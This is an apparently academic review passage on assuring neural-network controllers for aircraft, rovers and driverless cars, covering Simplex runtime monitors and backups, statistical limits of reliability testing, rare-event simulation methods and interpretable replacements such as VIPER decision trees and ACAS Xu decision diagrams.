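With an obstacle 2 metres ahead, the monitor lets the network continue at full speed, because 1.7 metres will remain at the next cycle. At 1.7 metres, continuing would leave only 1.4 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the backup applies the brakes and the rover stops 0.2 metres short of the obstacle. A monitor that checked only the present distance would let the rover continue at 1.7 metres, and braking at the next cycle would be too late to prevent a collision.

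The network can output any command without causing a collision, as long as the monitor, the backup and the prediction model are correct. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, describes this kind of arrangement for functions too complex to certify by conventional means. The backup can also be a human. In 2023, learned agents flew the US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights with safety pilots on board who could take over.

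In the original Simplex design, the backup stays in control once it takes over. Phan and colleagues add a rule for returning control to the network. In one version, the monitor simulates the network's next commands and switches back only if none of them would trigger another switch within a set time. In another, it waits until the plant is far enough from the switching boundary.

Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the backup is in control. The network continues to propose commands, a simulation predicts where each would have led, and training penalises the dangerous ones. Phan and colleagues tested these penalties on a simulated pendulum. Networks trained with the backup's commands substituted for the dangerous ones proposed a dangerous command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained on the dangerous commands themselves, with a penalty, proposed none. Retraining in service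 would conflict with the FAA's initial restriction to fixed networks, although a Simplex safety argument does not depend on the network's weights.

In their Simplex pendulum and rover, Nesti and colleagues ran the network and the safety functions in two isolated parts of the same computer, so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side would not disable the monitor. For the pendulum, the monitor calculates an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when it falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time.

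When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup restored its balance. But the monitor checked only the present state, because predicting the next one would have taken too much computing time. Nesti and colleagues relied instead on having estimated the recoverable region cautiously. Checking only the present state never caused a problem in their tests, but it means the system lacks the full Simplex guarantee.

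Their rover drove along a corridor with speed limits near walls and obstacles. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. In another test, they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The monitor limited the speed in the bends, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor.

### Whether a backup makes interpretability unnecessary

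If safety depends only on the monitor and the backup, understanding the network may seem unnecessary. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) extend this idea to the backup with a design that uses no information about the inside of either controller. Checks during operation replace the advance proof that the backup is safe, so the backup can also be a neural network. They prove that the design is safe, and in one case study it prevents collisions in groups of F-16s even though the controllers sometimes issue unsafe commands.

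The argument is convincing for a rover in a corridor, because the danger is being too close to an obstacle, a laser scanner measures that distance directly, and stopping is safe. Many other systems don't meet all three conditions.

False alarms are one difficulty. If a network issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and the monitor intervenes needlessly once in 100 hours, there are 100 false alarms for every real one. A more cautious monitor raises even more. Nesti and colleagues deliberately kept the safety zones at the sides of their rover small, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. Defenders can argue that a false alarm reduces performance but leaves a safe controller running, and that rules for switching back keep the interruption short. This argument works well for a rover but less well for a car on a motorway, where a sudden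 stop is itself dangerous.

Switching to a backup controller will not help if no manoeuvre can prevent a collision. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and in one of the ACAS Xu collisions that Bak and Tran found, the aircraft was too slow to escape. Defenders of backup controllers would restrict the network to conditions in which a safe escape always exists, or increase the sensors' range so that the system can act earlier. Both are sensible, but the first makes the network usable in fewer conditions.

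The recoverable region can also shrink without the monitor detecting it. If worn brakes halve the rover's deceleration, it needs 3 metres to stop instead of 1.5. A monitor that still uses the old figure will brake 1.7 metres from the obstacle, and the rover will hit it. Engineers can allow for worn brakes by enlarging the safety margin, but this causes more false alarms.

A monitor also does not correct mistakes that stay within its limits. For example, a monitor that only keeps x between −1 and 1 will never override the faulty one-variable controller, under which x settles at 0.099 instead of zero.

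Faulty perception is the most serious problem, because it can corrupt the input to both the network and the monitor. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state of the plant. Suppose instead that the rover's distance reading freezes at 5 metres while it keeps driving at 3 metres per second. After 1.2 seconds the obstacle is only 1.4 metres away, too close for the rover to stop, but the monitor is still using the 5-metre reading. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty laser scanner could defeat their monitor in this way. They recommend a separate check for sensor faults, which they did not build.

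Adding more sensors does not always solve this, because common-cause failures can also occur at the network's input. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that combining cameras, laser scanners and radar can fail when one cause affects several of them, or when software freezes or delays their data before the system combines it.

The defenders' best reply is that the monitor can have its own simple sensors. Nesti and colleagues' monitor uses the laser scanner, which measures distance without a neural network, and ignores the camera. This works if a simple sensor can measure the danger. A laser scanner can detect a vehicle ahead but not the colour of a traffic light. To detect the colour, the monitor needs image recognition, which usually means another neural network, and engineers then have to show that this second network is reliable enough.

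## Testing controllers against rare failures

Engineers can measure a network's reliability by running it for a long time and counting its failures. This works well if the network is allowed to fail once in a thousand hours, but if it is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, the test would take about 342,000 years on one machine.

### What a failure-free test proves

Suppose a controller fails with a small probability p in each hour of use. Its chance of getting through n hours without a failure is:

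(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance is 5% when pn = 3, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. A controller that fails more often than 3/n per hour has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. If a controller passes, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n per hour. After 300 failure-free hours, for example, they can claim a rate below one failure per 100 hours.

| Confidence | Rate that n failure-free hours support | Hours needed for 10⁻⁹ per hour | Years on one machine |
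|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7/n | 0.7 billion | 79,000 |
| 95% | 3/n | 3 billion | 342,000 |
| 99% | 4.6/n | 4.6 billion | 525,000 |

A single failure during the test raises the 3 to 4.7, so the test has to run more than 50% longer. The calculation assumes that each situation occurs as often in the test as in real use, that the controller stays the same throughout, and that someone notices every failure.

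Testing can demonstrate less strict targets. A reactor's protection system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so its target is a probability of failure per demand. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that 99% confidence in less than one failure per 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 failure-free demands, and less than one per 10,000 requires about 46,000. Engineers ran the larger test on the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, after the station had received its licence.

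Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, express the limit in another way. A system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of surviving another t₀ hours. To derive this, treat every failure rate as equally plausible before the test. After t₀ failure-free hours, a rate λ has a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀), and averaging over these weights gives:

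P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A fleet of a thousand airliners might fly 90 million hours in its lifetime. To establish a 90% chance that none of them ever has a particular rare failure, testing would have to last 810 million hours.

### Why debugging does not shorten the test

Engineers repair the faults they find during testing. Reliability growth models use the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the program will be after further repairs, so a shorter test might be enough.

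Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, tried this on data from six programs. The target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Waiting for a single failure at that rate would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

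One of the six programs failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. In the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs per second, the target is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input, which the program would reach after 23 repairs if the trend continued. But the 23rd fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

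Each repair also requires more testing than the last, because frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

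### Running the test on a computer

Butler and Finelli found that running a simulator faster than real time helps if the real system receives inputs slowly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their target takes 1.3 years. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests at that speed would run no faster than real time.

Simulating three billion hours is no longer absurd, because small networks run quickly on modern computers. ACAS Xu issues one advisory per second, so three billion hours contain about 10.8 trillion advisories. The simplified systems of Christensen and colleagues need less than a tenth of a millisecond per advisory on a desktop computer. One such computer could calculate all 10.8 trillion in about 34 years, and a thousand computers could do it in under two weeks. Simulating the aircraft and sensors would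 take additional time.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the software that runs the tests is trustworthy and whether the "oracle", the rule that decides if an output is correct, is right.

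### Starting from prior evidence

The 3/n rule doesn't account for what engineers know before the test. They may have proved some properties of the controller and reviewed its design, and Bayes' rule can combine the confidence they gained from this work with the test result. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes doing so with conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers need to specify only part of their prior belief, such as a 90% probability that the controller never fails, and the method uses worst-case assumptions for the rest.

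Suppose engineers hold that belief and the controller then passes a test of n hours. If the controller can fail, the worst case is a rate of about 1/n. The test would probably have revealed a much higher rate, and a much lower one would do less harm. The calculation has three steps:

1. A controller with a failure rate of 1/n passes the test with probability e⁻¹, or about 37%. The chance of having such a controller and seeing it pass is 10% × 37% = 3.7%.
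2. The chance of having a perfect controller, which always passes, is 90%. After a pass, the probability that the controller is imperfect is therefore 3.7 / 93.7, or 3.9%.
3. The expected failure rate is 0.039 × 1/n.

Reducing the expected failure rate to 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 39 million failure-free hours. If the engineers start out treating all failure rates as equally plausible, the expected rate after n failure-free hours is 1/n, so the test takes a billion hours. If they were 99% sure at the start, 3.7 million hours would be enough, which a thousand aircraft could fly in 15 months.

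The saving comes almost entirely from the prior belief, so the method is only as good as the evidence for that belief. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) think that good development practice is such evidence, because it makes a complete absence of faults more likely, although it does not support any particular failure rate. Some networks, however, cannot be perfect. Two people may label the same blurred image differently, and then no network can always be right. Zhao and colleagues therefore separate this unavoidable error from errors due to the network's design and training, and would claim confidence only that the avoidable errors are zero. They say that how to justify their method's other assumptions is still an open question.

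Littlewood also applies possible perfection to Sizewell B, which has a complex primary protection system with 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup. If the primary fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any fault, the probability that both fail is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per demand. This assumes that the primary's failures are unrelated to whether the backup has a fault, which is much more plausible than assuming that two imperfect programs fail independently. The same argument could apply to a neural controller with a simple, proven backup, wherever the backup can always prevent the accident.

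### Accepting a less demanding target

Littlewood and Strigini suggest setting less strict requirements for some systems, at least early in their service, and openly treating this as a political decision about acceptable risk. In their example, a moderately dependable surgical robot could already reduce risk because human surgeons make mistakes fairly often. Zhao and colleagues describe a gradual version, in which operators first use a system under restrictions and relax them as evidence accumulates.

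Some reliability requirements have become stricter. Sizewell B's protection system had to fail less than once in 10 million demands, and the one proposed for the UK EPR, a later British reactor design, had to fail less than once in a billion demands.

Aviation avoids the problem by not setting a failure rate for software. DO-178B, the predecessor of the current standard, omits one because the methods for estimating it did not inspire enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini criticised this as replacing a proof nobody can supply with a method known to be insufficient. Others have defended the standard by arguing that there is no point in requiring a number nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood acknowledges that the service records of modern airliners have borne out the engineers' judgement. Those records concern conventional software, so they provide little evidence about trained networks.

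### Driverless miles

For cars, the human driver is a less demanding target. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they meet it. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, showing a lower rate takes 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years and record 96 deaths. At the time, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

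Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

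The evidence on injuries is strong. The table implies that Waymo had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, and about three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58. Chance alone could not explain such a difference. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the 95% upper confidence bound on Waymo's true average is 7.8, which is still 87% below the human figure.

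The comparison has weak points. Human drivers report a smaller share of their crashes than Waymo does, which makes them look safer than they are. Waymo corrects for this only in the figure for all injuries, using a national estimate that may not fit every city. The uncorrected figures are probably biased against Waymo. The figures cover city streets without motorways or much snow, and Waymo's cars can ask a remote human for help in unusual situations.

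The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, independently checked the earlier record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. IIHS could not assess other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

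The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, and an average driver would have about a 5% chance of covering that distance without one. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet is safer than average would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million with one. Waymo says that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. The national rate also includes motorways and motorcycles, so 275 million miles is only a rough threshold for taxis on city streets. Waymo has indirect evidence from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

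Even this much driving would not satisfy an aviation regulator. At 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours. If no failures occurred in that time, the record would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 280 times the limit for a catastrophic failure of an airliner.

### Making rare failures common

Most simulated runs are uneventful and provide little information about rare failures. Suppose a controller fails once in a million runs, and engineers want to estimate this rate with a relative standard error of 10%. If they observe k failures, the standard error of that count is about √k, so the relative error is about 1/√k. They therefore need about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million runs.

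Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and then correcting for it:

1. Describe how often each condition x occurs in real use by a probability p(x).
2. Choose other probabilities q(x) that make dangerous conditions more common.
3. Run N simulations with conditions drawn from q.
4. Count each failure with a weight of p(x)/q(x).

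The estimated failure rate is:

(1/N) × the sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over all runs i that failed

For example, suppose a strong gust occurs in one run out of 10,000, and the controller fails in 1% of gusts and never otherwise. The true failure rate is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. If engineers simulate a gust in half of all runs, each failure has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs they see about 10,000 gusts and 100 failures, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, again one in a million. Plain sampling needs 5,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

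The method can greatly underestimate the failure rate if q gives too little probability to some way of failing. Suppose the controller also fails in one out of 100,000 calm runs, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true failure rate is then about 11 in a million. But there is a 90% chance that the 10,000 calm runs show no failure. In that case, the estimate stays at about one in a million and the calculated error stays at 10%, so the engineers get no warning that the estimate is wrong.

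Splitting doesn't require anyone to guess the dangerous conditions. It divides the path to a failure into stages, each of which is fairly likely once the previous one has happened. For two aircraft, the stages could be six shrinking distances, the last of which is the 500-foot collision limit. The computer saves the state of every run that gets within the first distance, starts many new runs from those states, and records what share reaches the second distance. It repeats this for each stage and multiplies the shares:

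P(collision) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(stage 6 | stage 5)

If each of the six shares is one in ten, their product is one in a million. With 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total, the standard error is about 10% of the estimate if the stages' errors are independent. The new runs must differ from each other. A network with fixed weights is deterministic, so the variation has to come from gusts, sensor noise or the other pilot. Splitting also requires warning signs before a failure, so it helps little with a network that behaves perfectly until one measurement crosses a boundary and then fails at once.

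### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures without estimating how often they occur. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it for the ACAS X family in 2015. An ordinary simulator picks the intruder's manoeuvres and the sensor noise at random. In adaptive stress testing, a search program picks them and learns from a score:

1. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance, and the score changes by the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. Unlikely disturbances therefore cost more.
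2. If the run ends without a collision, the program loses further points, and it loses more the further apart the aircraft stayed.
3. The program repeats this over many runs and favours choices that led to better scores.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable path to a collision scores best. For example, three disturbances with a probability of one in ten each (one in 1,000 together) score better than two with a probability of one in 1,000 each (one in a million together). This makes the results more useful to engineers than an arbitrary counterexample. But a search that finds no collision does not prove that the controller is safe.

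In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) combined a learned search with importance sampling. They trained the surrounding cars in a simulation to make a dangerous manoeuvre at the right moment, and weighted the results to recover the normal crash rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because almost every moment of driving is harmless and gives the program nothing to learn from, so they removed the harmless moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated traffic, and reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than normal driving.

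A speed-up of that size would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles to between 88,000 and 8.8 million. A test fleet could drive that far, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulated traffic was.

### Proving most cases and sampling the rest

Testers can also combine proof with sampling. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a tool that divides a program's possible inputs into regions and tries to prove that the program behaves the same way throughout each region. It calculates how often inputs fall into the proved regions and runs random tests only in the others.

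In one example, a single proof shows that a safety monitor behaves correctly for every input below 50, a range that accounts for 99.43% of use. Random tests of the whole program would reach the remaining 0.57% only about once in 176 runs, so testing only those inputs makes each run 176 times as informative.

The same idea reduces the amount of testing needed. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per run by testing alone takes three billion failure-free runs. If a proof rules out failure in all but a fraction w of use, testing has to cover only that fraction, which takes 3w / 10⁻⁹ failure-free runs.

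| Share of use without a proof | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| All of it | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion | none |

Ray and Thakkar tested the tool on ordinary programs that calculate with whole numbers. It found the exact failure rate for 59 of 126 benchmark programs, while proof alone found it for 51. On one rare-event problem, the tool reached a conclusion after about 520 runs, but when the required precision was high, plain sampling had not reached one after 200,000 runs.

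They did not test neural networks, but branch-and-bound verification works similarly. The benefit would depend on how much the proofs cover. Evans and Armellin's analysis of a spacecraft controller settled 92.2% of the starting area. If all starting points were equally likely and this result counted as a proof, testing the other 7.8% would still take 234 million runs.

Another approach fits a curve to a small sample. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose it as a way to certify AI systems for regulators. Their method, RoMA, makes many small random changes to an input, records the network's highest score for any wrong answer after each change, and fits a normal (bell-shaped) distribution to these scores. The tail of the curve gives the probability that the network outputs a wrong answer. On ACAS Xu networks, the results were within 1% of an exact count and took less than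 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours.

That agreement does not extend to very rare failures, because the sample contains none of them and the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. On a normal curve, a failure six standard deviations from the average has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. If the true spread is only 5% wider than the fitted one, the failure is more than five times as likely. Levy and Perl check that the scores fit a normal distribution, but the bulk of the scores gives little evidence about the far tail. The method is also open-loop, so it estimates the probability of a wrong answer rather than of a collision.

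### What the simulator leaves out

Running more simulations cannot reveal a failure whose cause is missing from the simulator. For example, the simulator for Bahnam and colleagues' racing drone did not model vision errors. Similarly, if simulated intruder aircraft always fly straight, the tests cannot show that a network mishandles turning ones.

Such doubts limit what simulated tests can show. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator omits something that makes the controller fail once in 100,000 hours. This possibility alone adds 0.001 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per hour to the expected failure rate, ten times the aviation limit, even after a trillion simulated hours without a failure. To get below the limit, engineers would have to be more than 99.99% sure that the simulator has no such omission.

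The probabilities p(x) can also be wrong. If the strong gust in the earlier example occurs once in 1,000 runs instead of once in 10,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, and engineers can't detect the error from the simulation results. Frequencies are hardest to measure for rare events, where they matter most. To estimate the rate of an event that occurs once in 10,000 hours to within 10%, engineers need about 100 occurrences, or a million hours of records. Ray and Thakkar assume that the frequencies are known exactly and leave the effect of errors in them to future work.

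A controller affects how often each situation occurs. A cautious controller rarely gets close to another aircraft, while a worse one may do so every day. Encounters recorded with an older controller may therefore have the wrong frequencies for a new one. Engineers should instead draw gusts, sensor errors and other pilots' actions from recorded data and simulate the control loop to produce the encounters. Earlier data will also miss how people adapt to the new controller. For example, drivers who learn that a driverless car always gives way may start to cut in front of it.

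### Retraining and old evidence

A failure-free record is evidence only for the version of the controller that was tested. Littlewood's cautious rule is to treat repaired software as a new program and count only the hours since the last repair, because a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the network and its operating conditions stay the same, although they cite early work on relaxing this assumption.

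In conventional software, engineers can often show that a repair changes only a few lines that no other function uses. Retraining a network usually changes all its weights, and the network uses the same weights in every state, so correcting the response to one encounter can spoil the response to another. Without further evidence, a billion hours of operation without a failure do not show that a network is still reliable after an hour of retraining.

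Part of the old evidence can survive if engineers compare the two networks:

P(new network fails on a flight) ≤ P(old network fails) + P(the flight reaches a state where their commands differ)

If retraining changes the commands only in states that one flight in a million reaches, it adds at most 10⁻⁶ to the failure probability per flight. This bound is useful for a car or a drone but far too weak for an airliner. Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and store corrections in a separate exceptions table, as the Safety Nets of Christensen and colleagues do. A new entry in the table changes the advisory only around one grid point.

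Waymo's mileage comes from many versions of its software. The company combines the data because figures for each version would be too uncertain, and it assesses each new release in a separate safety review. The combined record is therefore good evidence about how the company develops and checks its software, but weaker evidence about the version now on the road.

Retraining can also make the tests unreliable. If engineers add the failures they find to the training data and then repeat the same tests, the network may pass only because it has learned those cases. Engineers need new test cases each time they retrain the network.

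The 3/n rule, causes missing from the simulator and wrong frequencies limit tests of all software, because these limits don't depend on how the controller works inside. Small networks are in one respect easier to test than many conventional programs, because they run quickly and always take about the same time. Networks that process camera images are harder to test, because the simulator must reproduce light, dirt and texture well enough to cause the same mistakes as real images.

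The greatest disadvantage of networks is that they offer less of the prior evidence that could shorten a test. Reviewers can support a 90% belief that a conventional program is free of dangerous faults by reading the code and tracing each line to a requirement. They cannot find out which encounters an ACAS Xu network handles wrongly by reading its weights one by one.

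## What it means for a controller to be interpretable

People can understand some controllers completely, such as a thermostat. Anyone who knows its rule can predict its next command and work out that a thermometer reading two degrees too high will leave the room two degrees too cold. Nobody can make such predictions from the 13,305 weights of an ACAS Xu network. Zhang and Li call better interpretability a crucial need for industry in safety-critical applications.

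Engineers can build a controller that people can read directly. They can also keep the neural network and afterwards explain either a single command (a local explanation) or the whole controller (a global explanation). A third approach is to study the network's internal parts and work out what each neuron contributes. What a person can predict about the controller depends on the approach.

| Approach | Example | What a person can predict |
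|---|---|---|
| Readable controller | A formula with three numbers | The command in any state, worked out by hand |
| Local explanation | "The intruder's distance was the main reason for this turn" | How the command changes if that input changes slightly |
| Global explanation | A short list of rules that imitates the network | The command in most states, except where the rules and the network differ |
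| Internal analysis | "This neuron responds to intruders on the left" | What changes if that neuron fails or someone alters it |

The explanation's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the network computes, limits the accuracy of the predictions in the last three rows.

### Verifiable, deterministic and recorded controllers

A controller is verifiable if someone can prove that it has a stated property. Reluplex proves properties of networks that nobody can read. Conversely, a one-line rule for braking a rover is easy to read, but nobody can prove that the rover will stop in time without knowing how slippery the floor is.

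Determinism is also separate from interpretability. A network with fixed weights is deterministic, yet an engineer may be unable to predict what it will command without running it. The rule "if the intruder is straight ahead, toss a coin to choose left or right" is easy to understand but not deterministic.

A record of a controller's inputs and outputs shows what it did in the recorded states, but not what it would do in others. Even a complete record may explain little. The ACAS Xu tables, for example, list the scores of every advisory at about 450 million grid points. Anyone can look up a single encounter, but the tables don't give reasons for the scores or an overview of the controller's behavior.

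### A formula with three gains

Many industrial controllers use a formula with three fixed numbers, called gains. For example:

u = −(0.6x + 0.1s + 0.2d)

Here x is the current deviation, s is the sum of all deviations so far, and d is the change in x since the last step. If x = 1, s = 2 and d = −0.5, the command is −(0.6 + 0.2 − 0.1) = −0.7. An engineer can work this out on paper, see how much each term contributed, and adjust one gain knowing exactly how each command will change.

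Predicting how the whole loop behaves takes more than a readable controller formula. If the plant follows next x = 1.1x + u, where x is the deviation, and the controller commands u = −1.5x, the next deviation is −0.4x and the plant settles quickly. If the measurement arrives one step late, the command is −1.5 times the previous deviation, and the deviation oscillates and grows by about 22% per step on average. The formula is equally readable in both cases, but it does not include the delay that causes the failure.

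A single linear formula also cannot apply different rules in different situations. ACAS Xu has to switch abruptly from a left turn to a right turn at certain boundaries, and no set of three gains can produce that switch.

### Turning a network into a decision tree

A decision tree can be an interpretable controller. It consists of yes-or-no questions about the measurements, such as "Is the pole leaning more than two degrees to the right?", and the answers lead to a command. The questions and the possible commands are the tree's nodes.

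*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a trained network. VIPER needs the network's choice of action in each state and an estimate of the total reward that would follow each possible action.

1. The network controls the plant, and the program records the states it reaches and the action it takes in each.
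2. Each state gets a weight, which is the estimated score of the network's action minus that of the worst action.
3. The program draws a new sample from all the recorded states, picking each one with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to this sample.
5. The tree controls the plant, and the program adds the states it reaches to the data, together with the action the network would have taken in each.
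6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a set number of rounds, 80 in one experiment, and the program keeps the best tree.

The loop of running, labelling and retraining comes from DAgger, and VIPER adds the weights. Suppose three actions would score 10, 9.9 and 9.8 in one state, and 10, 2 and 0 in another. Each state's weight is the gap between its best and worst scores, so the weights are 0.2 and 10, and the second state is 50 times as likely to enter the sample. The tree's questions therefore focus on states where a mistake would lower the score most.

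A controller can agree with an expert in most states and still perform badly. Bastani and colleagues give the extreme example of a corridor with one crucial exit, where a controller that differs from the expert in a single state misses the exit and scores nothing, while another that differs in almost every state gets nearly the full score. For a related algorithm, they prove a bound on performance loss in which harmless mistakes count for little. The proof does not extend to decision trees, so the support for VIPER, their decision-tree method, comes from experiments.

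| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified version of the video game Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated two-legged runner ("half-cheetah") | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The scores in the first three rows are the highest possible, and in the last task the tree scored about 4% less than the network, so little performance is lost. Much more readability is lost as the trees grow. A tree with three nodes is a single question with two answers, and one with 31 fits on a page, but nobody can keep 9,757 nodes in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accepts that one can always list the rules behind a single action of a VIPER tree, but says deep trees are not interpretable because a person cannot carry out the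 computation. In the Pong experiments no tree was more than 16 levels deep, so a person could follow any one decision even though the whole tree was too large to grasp.

Much of a tree's size comes from the last bit of performance. In Atari Pong, a tree of 127 nodes scored 20 out of 21, and the last point required another 642. Plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the full score. Smaller trees may exist, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER does not find the best trade-off between size and score. Some networks cannot be represented as a tree, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that a tree extracted from such a network performs poorly.

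Large trees are still much easier to check than networks. For the 769-node tree, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far each of five states could change before the tree's action changed, which took less than three seconds per state. For a neural network that played the game, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

In the simplified Pong, a proof tool found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined this case and found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added one question at the top of the tree to handle that region, and the tool then proved that the tree never loses.

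The original network did not have this fault, although it may have had others. An extracted tree is a new controller, so a proof about the tree does not cover the network. Engineers benefit from the proof only if they install the tree in place of the network.

A readable controller with a perfect score can also be wrong. The pole-balancing score required only that the pole stay above a certain height, and neither the network nor the three-node tree brought it to rest upright. To prove stability, Bastani and colleagues had to extract another tree from a conventional controller instead of the network, and the proof covers only small deviations.

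### An exact copy that nobody can read

For ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues avoided approximation by storing the advisories in binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram also branches on yes-or-no questions, but where two branches would continue identically, both lead to a single stored copy of the continuation.

The order of the questions affects how many a decision tree needs. For the rule "(A and B) or (B and C)", a tree that asks about B first needs three questions, because the answer is no whenever B is false. A tree that starts with A needs four, because it has to ask about B on both branches.

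Boniol and colleagues numbered the grid values of each input and wrote the numbers in binary, which takes 30 bits for the whole encounter. They chose a numbering in which neighbouring values differ by one bit. Neighbouring encounters usually have the same advisory, so this creates more identical branches to merge. They built one diagram for each of the five previous advisories. The one for "strong right" had 902,180 nodes at first and 483,638 after a program searched for a better order of questions.

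The result matches the tables at every grid point, and it is small and fast:

| | Memory per previous advisory | Average time per advisory on a desktop computer |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | 123 microseconds |
| Neural networks | 0.5 MB | 1.6 microseconds |
| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB | 0.5 microseconds |

The size comparison unfairly favors the diagrams because the tables also store the scores. Boniol and colleagues put the fair figure for a table at about 94 MB. ACAS Xu combines the scores when there are several intruders, so without them the system can handle only one at a time. Storing the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. For a single intruder, though, the five diagrams together take about 12 MB, a tenth of what Julian and colleagues thought older avionics could hold, so the main reason for using a network no longer applies.

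The diagrams are also easy to check. Boniol and colleagues tested ten properties that researchers had earlier proposed for the networks, and four failed for at least one previous advisory. They identified a specific encounter for each failure, and the original table gave the same advisory every time, so the certified tables violate these properties too. *Reluplex* had checked the properties on only some of the 45 networks, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Either the tables or the properties need correcting, but the diagrams don't show which.

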